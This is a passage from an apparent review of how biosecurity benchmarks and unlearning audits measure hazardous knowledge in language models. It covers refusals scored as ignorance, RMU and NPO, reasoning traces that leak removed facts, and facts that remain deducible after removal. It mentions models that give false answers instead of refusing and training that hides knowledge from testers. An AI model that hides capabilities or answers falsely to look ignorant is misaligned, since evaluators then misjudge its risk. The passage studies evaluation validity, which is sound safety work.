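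Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain why the filtered models did worse. When the researchers trained two of the models on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, the robust score rose by about two points for both the filtered and the unfiltered model.

The question format also changed which safeguard looked better. Circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to disrupt its processing of hazardous text, reduced multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but filtering reduced fill-in scores more. The filtered models did well on other biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a low score without such a passage does not show what a model could do with a search tool.

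### Tests of practical judgement

Some newer tests ask about laboratory problems that textbooks rarely cover. The best known is VCT, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet, and many include images.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading 2025 reasoning model outperformed 94% of these virologists.

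The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the expert gets a six-statement question right 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. Someone who judges 90% of statements correctly gets 0.9⁶ = 53%, so a model that scores twice as high as the experts does not know twice as much. Blind guessing scores almost nothing under this rule, which is a clear advantage over WMDP.

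Meta's test of laboratory knowledge shows a similar effect. The four models scored 70 to 77% on questions with one right answer and 29 to 42% on questions with several right answers, although the two sets contain different questions.

Open models now far exceed the expert scores. In November 2026, Reflection AI compared 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and the company's own Beam scored 52%, while experts had scored 21.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%.

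Models can still improve on these tests, but the tests no longer separate the leading models well. The top five on the pathogen test scored within one point of each other, a gap far too small for 100 questions to measure reliably. Beam came first on that test but eighth on one of general molecular biology, so its ranking depends on which test is used.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the biorisk evaluations published by eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They considered VCT substantially more informative than WMDP, whose questions reminded them of a science quiz. They thought the difference might be because WMDP's designers wanted to support unlearning research rather than measure practical laboratory knowledge.

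They considered a low score on such tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. Making a biological weapon also takes equipment and manual skill, which written questions cannot test. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions when it released Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger either.

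Their reassurance about low scores holds only for a model that answers willingly, reasons in writing and has not had knowledge removed.

Average scores can also hide progress on the questions that matter most. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND used item response theory to examine what newer models can do that older ones could not (*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, 2026). They found that many of the benchmark tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

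Suppose every strong model answers the same 85 of a test's 100 questions correctly, and the other 15 are hard. If one model answers three of the hard questions and its successor answers 12, the total rises only from 88 to 97, even though the successor answers four times as many hard questions. Reporting the hard questions separately would reveal the change. Whether it matters for safety depends on whether those questions correspond to obstacles an attacker would face.

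### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Most scoring rules give the same mark to a model that refuses to answer and one that does not know the answer. *FUSE* records a wrong, empty or unreadable reply as a zero in its knowledge test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on a long virology design task. Ai2 counts both refusing and failing as the desired result when it uses WMDP as a safety benchmark.

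Counting refusals as wrong answers is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would receive, but misleading as an estimate of what the model knows. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly and refuses a fraction r, the fraction it could have answered correctly is between a and a + r.

Reflection AI reported refusals separately for one of its knowledge tests, World-Class Biology, in which models write out answers to research problems. Beam answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%, so it would have scored between 37.9% and 42.8% if it had answered them all. Leaving out the refused questions gives 39.8% and moves Beam from eighth place to sixth. But that figure assumes Beam would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the rest, and the refused questions may have been harder.

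Refusals are rarer on WMDP. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. Proxy questions are far enough from the hazard that models usually answer them. On a separate benchmark of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6%, so a knowledge test made of such requests would mostly measure Beam's willingness to answer.

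Counting refusals does not catch every case of withheld knowledge. The censored Qwen3 models described earlier often gave false answers instead of refusing. If a model had learned to do the same with hazardous topics, it would choose a wrong option, and the tester would record an ordinary error. In a 2026 pre-release evaluation, SecureBio found that models with strong general reasoning had blind spots on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Testers cannot tell from a score alone whether a model with such a blind spot lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained in a way that discourages using it.

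### Which errors are larger

For ordinary open models on WMDP biology, the errors that inflate an estimate of recall seem much larger than those that lower it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues tested scored 16 to 26 points lower without the options, though awkward wording in the fill-in version may explain part of that drop. Correcting for refusals would add at most a point or two to the WMDP scores that Meta reported. FUSE therefore treats a multiple-choice score as an upper bound on what a model could recall without options.

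A proxy set can also overstate a model's hazardous knowledge, because most of the questions are about basic science. Of the 3,773 biology and chemistry questions in FUSE, only 304 concern a specific hazard. Eleven of 12 commercial models scored lower on those questions, by as much as 7.3 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Most of the 304 are about chemistry, so the result is weaker evidence about biology.

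Formatting errors lower scores, but testers can often correct them. Meta used a second model to extract answers that CWM and Llama 4 Maverick had written in the wrong format. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat clear choices as missing. Reflection AI therefore removed the sign before marking. The prompt also affects scores. CWM did best on the text-only biology and chemistry tests when Meta gave it no general instructions before the question.

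The developers make only modest claims about these scores. Meta cautions that its tests do not cover every ability that could help in the real world, and it did not test whether a malicious user could make CWM more dangerous by retraining it. Reflection AI cautions that VCT does not directly measure how much a model would improve a user's experiments. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that WMDP tests facts related to biological risk and may miss other abilities that misuse would require, such as interpreting images and using tools.

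A score that sets an upper bound on recall does not set one on use. The score could also underestimate recall, rather than overestimate it, if the developer has trained the model to withhold or forget hazardous knowledge. Shortcuts would still raise the score, but that training might lower it by far more than the few points that ordinary refusals take off.

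## How the form of the question changes the verdict on unlearning

An unlearned model can seem to have lost a fact when asked for it in one format but still produce it when asked in another. Developers usually try to remove a fact by training the model on documents or on one type of question. The model may learn only to avoid certain words or to refuse that type of question. If so, auditors who test with the same words or question type will overestimate how much it has forgotten.

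### How RMU changes a model

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, uses two sets of text, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For computer security, they collected documents from GitHub. They wanted a method that could remove a whole area of knowledge from limited examples, so they did not train on the questions themselves.

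The method changes the hidden states at one chosen layer of the network, in four steps:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, u, and multiply it by a constant, c, to set its size.
2. Give the model a passage from the forget set and measure how far its hidden states are from c·u.
3. Give a passage from the retain set to both the model and an unaltered copy, and measure how far apart their hidden states are.
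4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce both distances, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with new passages.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the two distances as one loss, which training makes as small as possible:

L = E_f ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² + γ E_r ‖M_θ(x) − M_θ₀(x)‖².

Here x is a passage, θ stands for the weights that training changes, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. M_θ(x) stands for the model's hidden states at the chosen layer when it reads x. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. E_f averages over passages in the forget set, E_r averages over passages in the retain set, and γ sets how much the retain set counts.

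Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and c·u is (3, 4). A forget passage that produces (3, 1) adds 9 to the loss. A retain passage that produced (2, 2) in the original model and now produces (2, 3) adds 1, multiplied by γ. Training therefore moves (3, 1) towards (3, 4) and (2, 3) back towards (2, 2). Later layers then receive much the same meaningless input whatever the hazardous passage was about, and the model tends to answer badly. The loss doesn't measure whether the model still holds the facts in the passage. Li and colleagues needed to change only three neighbouring layers, so most of the network stayed the same.

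The choice of texts also limits what unlearning can do. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as their retain set because the method worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different. The retain set therefore did little to protect introductory virology, which RMU also removed. The forget set also seems to miss some of the sources that models learned the tested facts from. *SHRED* (2026) reports a search of the forget texts for long words from the correct WMDP answers. The search found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences.

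### Three ways to score one question

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in 2025) compares 12 methods, including RMU, and sorts them into three families. RMU and similar methods disturb hidden states. A second family makes the forget text less probable. Its best-known member, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises the model for giving that text as high a probability as the original model did. Methods in the third family train the model to reply "I don't know" or to refuse in some other way.

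Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947, an example from *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025). An auditor can score the question about his birth year in at least three ways.

- **Likeliest letter:** The model sees the question and four options, one of which is "B. 1947". Software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model considers most probable as the next token. Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way.
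- **Likeliest text:** This is essentially the rule of the fill-in version of WMDP described earlier. The model's answer is the option a with the highest value of (1/|a|) log P(a | q), where q is the question without its options and |a| is the number of tokens in the option.
- **Free generation:** The model writes an answer, and a person or another program judges whether it is correct.

If unlearning only makes "1947" less probable, the model will do worse on free generation and on tests that pick the most probable answer text. It may still choose B when it has to pick a letter, because the training never made that letter less probable. A model that can no longer write coherent sentences will fail at free generation, even if it still gives the right letter the highest probability of the four.

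### The ranking of methods depends on the format

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, Zephyr-7B, before and after unlearning with RMU and NPO. Using 100 questions from each of the three WMDP subjects, they measured how readily each model could be brought to give the correct answer, then changed what counted as giving it. The table compares the unlearned models' success with the original model's.

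| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the right letter above the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Rank the right letter above every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Write the text of the right answer | Lower in biology and cybersecurity | Mostly higher |

An auditor would conclude that NPO worked well if the test compared the right letter with every other token, but that it had backfired if the test required written answers. The difference between the top two rows also suggests that the unlearned models often still assigned the right letter a higher probability than the wrong ones, but assigned an even higher probability to a token that was not one of the options.

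Fan's team also found that models with similar multiple-choice scores can behave differently when answering in their own words. The team used two methods, NPO and RMU, to unlearn WMDP's biology material from separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The NPO model chose the right option 28% of the time and the RMU model 27%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team then had the models write their answers and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct option. The original model succeeded on 70% of questions, the RMU model on 16% and the NPO model on 2%.

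NPO seems to have removed more knowledge, but it also damaged the model's ability to write. In one sample reply, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters. It also did substantially worse than the RMU model on open-ended tests of mathematics and following instructions, and scored 46% on MMLU compared with RMU's 60%. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the model's values for the four letters down to similar low levels, whereas RMU had kept them closer to their original levels and changed their order. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model can no longer write a proper answer to anything on the topic.

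The RMU model's 16% is also hard to interpret. A sample reply from the original model repeats an option's letter and wording, which suggests that the prompts still listed the options. If they did, a model that knew nothing could sometimes write the right one by luck, so 16% is not good evidence that the RMU model remembered anything.

The two studies found different effects of NPO on written answers. After NPO, answers were more likely to be correct in Feng's tests but almost never correct in Fan's. The studies used different base models, and Feng's team searched for prompts that would bring out the answer, whereas Fan's team simply asked. Neither result shows how NPO will affect another model, but both are good evidence against judging a method by one format.

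### Forgetting a form of words

Ye and colleagues measured how much forgetting carries over from one format to another. They applied four unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, targeting its knowledge of 200 well-known people. Two methods trained the model to refuse direct questions about these people. The other two, NPO and gradient ascent (normal training run in reverse), made ordinary text about them less probable. The table shows how far each method reduced the probability of the right answer, as a percentage of its original value.

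| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Preference training towards refusal | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 |

Refusal tuning was the best method on direct questions, the third best on filling in blanks, and almost useless on multiple choice. The multiple-choice figures slightly understate the effect of all four methods, because a model that has forgotten everything still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%. Llama 3 began at 71.5%, so the largest possible reduction, from there to 25%, was about 65%. Refusal tuning achieved only about a tenth of that.

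Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for each pair of methods. The refusal methods trained the model on direct questions, so it refused less often as the format became less like a direct question. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text, so their effect carried over to direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. But multiple choice required the model to answer with a letter, which had not been part of the training.

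The pattern differed somewhat in a second model, Mistral 7B. All four methods again affected multiple choice least among these formats, but on those questions the refusal methods reduced the right answer's probability by about 11% and the other two by only about 3%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a given type of method will always fail on a given type of question.

The apparent forgetting also extended to facts that Llama 3 was supposed to keep. Refusal tuning cut the probability of the right answer to direct questions about these facts by 48.1%, compared with 58.1% for the facts the model was supposed to lose. The model had apparently become reluctant to answer direct questions in general. On multiple choice the reductions were 5.3% and 5.7%, so there was almost no selective forgetting. An auditor who tested only the facts to be lost could have mistaken this reluctance for the removal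 of those facts.

Models also differ in which question formats show the most forgetting. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. The error rate fell sharply when the questions stated the same claims in words that were not in the unlearning data. An audit that reuses the wording of that data can therefore overstate forgetting, whatever question format it uses.

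By contrast, Li and colleagues found that forgetting carried over to new content. They had withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions from the public set, and RMU lowered scores on these about as much as on the published ones. But the private questions were also multiple choice, so they did not test whether the effect extended to other ways of asking.

### Refusal that looks like forgetting

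Results differed especially widely between formats in Ronchetti (2026), *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. The paper's method trains a model to make hazardous text less probable, while restricting the changes to have little effect on how the model processes closely related harmless requests. Ronchetti applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and tested the result in two ways.

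The first test used 519 hazardous requests from the ConceptGuard benchmark. The original model complied with 93 of them (17.9%) and the altered model with 8 (1.5%), a reduction of 91.4%. The second test used WMDP's 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Accuracy fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, or about 26 fewer correct answers.

The two tests used different questions, so the comparison does not show that the model withheld the same facts it recognised. The 91.4% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the original model already refused about 82% of the requests. A model can also comply with a request but answer it incorrectly. Even so, Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly made the model refuse more often and did not erase the facts.

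Results from other models support that interpretation. SmolLM3-3B complied with almost every hazardous request both before and after unlearning. The method seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which this model lacked. Granite-4.2-3B did lose much of its ability to answer the WMDP questions, falling from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also lost general ability, as its MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%.

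In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of Reflection AI avoided the problem of different questions by testing the same harmless facts in two formats. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the altered models to judge each one with a yes or no. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the altered models favoured it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

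A user would have gained little from this. Across all 159 facts, including those for which the right answer was not suggested, the altered models favoured the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The researchers had also looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment. Still, the small drop from 96.2% to 90.8% is strong evidence that the altered models could recognise these facts almost as well as before, even though they refused to state them.

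Proud and Fram saw a similar split with RMU, although every version they tried damaged other abilities more than they were willing to accept. They conclude that developers cannot yet rely on unlearning alone to show that a model with public weights is safe.

### When an audit supplies the answers

Knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove has often proved recoverable. Some auditors therefore intervene in the model or its prompt, and treat a higher score afterwards as a sign that the knowledge was there all along. Feng and colleagues warn that the model may have learned the answers from the intervention itself.

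An existing dataset describes 200 fictitious authors, and researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each, 2,000 in total. They gave a small model, Phi-1.5, up to 500 of these questions with the answers as practice, and its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before the fictitious authors were invented, so it could not have been recovering lost knowledge about them. The questions apparently shared patterns that helped the model pick correct answers about authors who were not in the practice set.

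If the same thing had happened with an unlearned model, an auditor would probably have concluded that the unlearning had failed. Audits can therefore understate success as well as overstate it. As a control, auditors can apply the same intervention to a model that never learned the facts and see how far its score rises. Such models are easy to find when the facts are about invented authors but rare when they are about hazardous science, since most large models were trained on much the same scientific literature.

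In one audit meant to bring out hidden knowledge, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when Feng's team graded the letters it chose, but 26.3% when they graded the text of its answers. They suggest that the audit's intervention may have made the model better at choosing letters without restoring the underlying facts.

Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for every format side by side and limit how much new information their tests supply. The results from Ye's and Fan's teams suggest adding questions, in each of those formats, about facts the model was meant to keep. If the model fails those too, its low score on the forget set may be due to refusal or general damage.

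### What a reasoning model writes before its answer

When a model reasons in writing, auditors can check its reasoning as well as its final answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues applied RMU to two such models from DeepSeek, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and tested them on WMDP. The unlearning worked fairly well judging by the final answers, whose accuracy fell from 61.8% to 30.7% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 30.6% for the larger.

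The researchers then had an OpenAI model read the reasoning before each answer. They counted a leak if the reasoning added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one. After unlearning, 19.7% of the smaller model's reasoning and 31.2% of the larger model's still leaked, down from 72.5% and 86.5%. Grading only the final answers would have missed these leaks, which anyone able to read the reasoning could have used.

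Some of these leaks may be luck. The judge counted any support for the right answer as a leak, and a model that argues for a random option will support the right one a quarter of the time. The researchers also relied on one model to judge what was relevant. Still, the larger model's reasoning leaked more often even though both models' final answers were about equally accurate, so the final answers evidently did not measure how much useful material the reasoning contained.

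Instructing the models to skip their reasoning made little difference. Applying RMU to the reasoning as well as to the hazardous documents did help, but on its own it reduced the smaller model's average score on three tests of hard mathematics and science problems from 52.7% to zero. Wang and colleagues prevented most of the damage in both models by adding a term to the loss that kept their hidden states steady on worked mathematical solutions.

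With that addition, leaks fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and to zero for the larger. Their final-answer accuracy was 30.9% and 30.7%, almost the same as after ordinary RMU, so an audit of final answers could not have distinguished the models that still leaked from those that leaked little or nothing.

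## Whether removing a fact also removes what follows from it

A developer who removes a fact from a model usually wants to remove what follows from it too. If the developer removes the fact of Tom Cruise's citizenship, the model should also have trouble naming the continent his country is in. An auditor who asks about the continent tests whether the model can use the removed fact, not only whether it can state it.

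Unlearning can fail here in three ways. The model may no longer state the fact but still use it as a step in a chain of reasoning. It may have lost the fact but kept other facts from which it follows. Or the developer may have removed too much, so that a model meant to forget one American's citizenship also forgets that of other Americans. Researchers have looked for all three failures using harmless facts about famous people, invented families and the Harry Potter novels.

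### Using a removed fact inside a chain

In an early audit of this kind, *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) unlearned about 520 unedited facts from the knowledge-editing benchmark MQuAKE in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. They then asked multi-hop questions, most of which depended on one removed fact. For example, after removing the name of Tesla's chief executive, they asked where Tesla's chief executive was born.

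Used alone, the unlearning methods ruined both models after one pass through the facts. The useful results come from versions of the methods that also trained the models on facts they should keep. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct answer was the model's top prediction, before and after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and this extra training.

| Questions | Llama before | Llama after | Phi before | Phi after |
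|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, about removed facts | 99.2 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| Multi-hop, with a removed fact | 98.1 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Direct, about kept facts | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.7 | 73.3 |
| Multi-hop, with kept facts only | 98.3 | 95.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

Llama's score fell by 32 points on direct questions about the removed facts, but by only 8 on the multi-hop questions that depended on them. It also fell by 3 points on multi-hop questions about kept facts, so the removal accounts for roughly 5 of the 8 points. Phi's multi-hop scores rose for both removed and kept facts. Choi and colleagues think the rise for kept facts was probably because Phi had been undertrained on the data.

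Incomplete unlearning explains part of this result. Llama still answered direct questions about two-thirds of the removed facts correctly, so chains that used those facts could be expected to succeed. But if 90% of the chains succeeded and only 67% of the facts survived, Llama must have got the chain right and the direct question wrong at least 23% of the time. The same subtraction gives 52% for Phi. Both figures assume that each chain used one removed fact and that facts in chains survived as often as the others.

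The measure is too lenient to establish that a model is using a fact it cannot state, although these look like such cases. The original Llama passed on 98% of the multi-hop questions, yet its written answers to them overlapped with the correct answers by only 29%. A model apparently needs to know much less to pass this check than to write the answer. The overlap for Phi's written answers to the multi-hop questions did fall, from 53% to 27%. But it fell almost as far, from 54% to 32%, on questions that involved only kept facts, so most of the loss was general damage to the model.

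The same problem appeared when the researchers increased the forget set from 1% to 10% of the data. Multi-hop scores fell further on the removed facts, but they fell by a similar amount on the facts the model should have kept. An auditor who tested only the removed facts would have concluded that unlearning had improved.

Choi and colleagues also proposed a remedy that splits a question into steps, has the original model answer each one, and refuses to reply if the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of those answers. This can hide a fact's consequences from a user. But it still runs the original model, which contains the fact, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to publish the weights.

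### Deducing a removed fact from facts that remain

A fact can be missing from the weights and still be easy to work out. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can infer the one that was removed.

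Wu and colleagues say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

K is the set of facts the model originally contained, U is the set it has lost, and R is a set of rules, such as "a husband's child is also his wife's child." Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

There is often more than one way to block a deduction. If the model knew only the three facts above, a developer could remove the target and the marriage, or the target and Wyatt's parentage. Each pair is a minimal set, because restoring either of its facts would make the target available again. The researchers score a method by the largest share of any minimal set M that it removed:

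coverage = max |U ∩ M| / |M|.

Removing only the target gives a coverage of 1/2. Wu's team call this measure "recall", in the statistical sense, not the sense of remembering facts. A second measure is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

They trained four models, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, on 700 facts about 100 invented people. Family relationships made up 400 of the facts, and the other 300 were birth years, birthplaces and jobs. A set of 48 rules connected the family relationships. They then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, using four unlearning methods.

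No method reached 80% coverage while keeping 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts at that level of coverage. On the two smallest models, no method kept more than 66%. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of other facts, but blocking every way to deduce a single fact sometimes meant removing more than ten facts. The losses were greatest among facts close to the target. After gradient ascent, the Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

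Even 80% coverage would not be a success, because a method that removed only four of the five facts in a minimal set would, by definition, leave the target deducible. But the test is too harsh in another respect, because it counts a fact as available whenever the rules imply it, even if the model can't make the deduction. Models often fail to combine facts without written steps. The test is therefore a better measure of what a patient user could deduce from facts collected from the model than of what the model could answer unaided. The rules also may not hold, since Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother.

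The supporting facts are harder to list outside an invented family. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Together, these facts are strong evidence that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but not proof, because meteorites also form craters. The paper also points out that some facts are much more firmly established in models than others, and that ignoring this difference can make unlearning look more effective than it was.

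One response is to remove the supporting facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts from which a given model could rebuild the target fact, including associations that never mention it by name. It then looks for the smallest set of removals that breaks every verified path to the target. Paths missing from the map may remain intact. If the supporting facts are useful in themselves, as introductory science is, the developer also has to decide how many of them to give up.

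### Losing neighbouring facts

A crude way to make a model forget that Tom Cruise is American is to make it avoid the answer "American" to any question. It would then also get the artist Andy Warhol's citizenship wrong. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that checks for this error and for whether the model can still answer multi-hop questions, which combine the forgotten fact with others. The benchmark covers 200 famous people and contains 664 basic questions, 1,992 rewordings of them, 1,714 multi-hop questions, and 4,671 questions that have the same answer as a basic question but are about somebody or something else.

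The researchers had the model unlearn 5% of the basic questions and stopped once it did no better on them than guessing. Every test question had three options, so guessing is right a third of the time. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers. The last gives the model's score on multi-hop questions about other facts minus its score on those that depended on removed facts, in percentage points.

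| Method | Removed facts, reworded | Other facts | Same answer, different question | Multi-hop difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 | −2.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0 | 48.9 | 37.2 | −3.3 |
| Gradient ascent with practice on kept facts | 34.0 | 77.6 | 66.5 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 38.7 | 60.8 | 52.8 | −1.0 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 6.1 |
| KLUE | 36.7 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 16.3 |

The multi-hop differences come from a published score that averages a model's accuracy on the chains it should keep with its error rate on the chains it should lose. A model scores about 50 whether it has forgotten nothing or everything. Subtracting 50 from the score and doubling the result gives the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of chain. For NPO that difference is close to zero, so the model was about equally accurate on both kinds, but the score doesn't show whether it kept both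 or lost both.

KLUE, the researchers' own method, changes only the parts of the network that contribute most to answering a given question. It was the most selective method, but most of the others barely distinguished the chains that should be removed from those that should be kept. In one case, gradient ascent combined with training on the facts to be kept removed the fact of Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, but left the model's score for "United States dollar" as her country's currency unchanged at 0.576. KLUE cut that score to 0.216. The models had to answer in a single word, so the benchmark may miss chains that they could complete by reasoning in writing.

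Unlearning a fact also lowered the model's scores on unrelated facts with the same answer. After gradient ascent with practice removed Khloé Kardashian's birthplace, Los Angeles, the model's score for Los Angeles as the birthplace of the singer Jamie Grace fell from 0.556 to 0.264. Across the benchmark, that method lowered scores by 13 points on same-answer questions and 8 points on other facts. Avoiding particular answers therefore explains some of the loss on same-answer questions, but more of that loss was general.

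This benchmark and the deep-unlearning test can require opposite results. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model must lose the name of Charles III's mother but keep the name of Prince Andrew's. Charles and Andrew are brothers, so a model that retains that relationship and the name of Andrew's mother still supplies everything needed to deduce the removed fact. An auditor cannot call either result a failure until somebody decides whether the developer wanted the fact to be hard to recover or only wanted the model to stop stating it.

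### Six ways to depend on a fact

Most of these audits use simple chains, in which the answer to one step is the subject of the next. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested whether the result changes when a question depends on the removed fact in some other way. They had a model write questions in six logical forms, 500 of each from MQuAKE's facts and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books:

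- A chain (hypothetical syllogism): on which continent is the country of which Louis Joseph was a citizen?
- A rule applied to a case (modus ponens): what does Harry Potter have to do as a Seeker, given that every Seeker in the sport of Quidditch has to catch the Snitch?
- Another name for the same thing (Leibniz's law): a model that knows where Mark Twain was born has to say where Samuel Clemens was born.
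- A shared property (conjunctive composition): what do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? Both are owls.
- Elimination (disjunctive syllogism): if the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it?
- A failed consequence (modus tollens): if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and somebody will not learn it, what follows?

The researchers applied six unlearning methods to three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B). Three of the methods were gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The fourth, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the model heavily on the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting makes the model attend less to the important words in the forget set.

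The original models differed in how well they answered each form, so Qian and colleagues measured the relative fall in accuracy, which they call forget quality:

FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning).

If a model correctly answered 80% of the questions in one form before unlearning and 20% afterwards, its forget quality would be 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, or 75 on the table's scale. A score of zero means accuracy did not change. The table gives the results for Llama.

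| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule and case | Other name | Shared property | Elimination | Failed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
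| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

An auditor who asked only direct questions could overestimate or underestimate how well a method removes a fact. The task-vector method scored 59.0 on direct questions but only 27.6 on questions about a failed consequence. RMU scored only 22.0 on direct questions but more than 80 on three of the other question forms.

A negative value means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. Attention shifting's −54.8 on rules and cases means accuracy rose to about 1.55 times its original level. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model facts it didn't know, so it probably changed how the model answered. Under one set of marking instructions that the researchers published, a reply counts as correct if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. If they marked these questions the same way,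 a model could have raised its accuracy just by writing longer replies.

The pattern also depended on the model. On Qwen3-14B, RMU scored between 10.8 and 19.0 on the three forms where it had scored above 80 on Llama. Forget quality was lower on ordinary chains than on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and higher in eight. Elimination questions gave steadier results for gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method, with the lowest or second-lowest forget quality of the seven columns on all three models.

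### What a right or wrong answer proves

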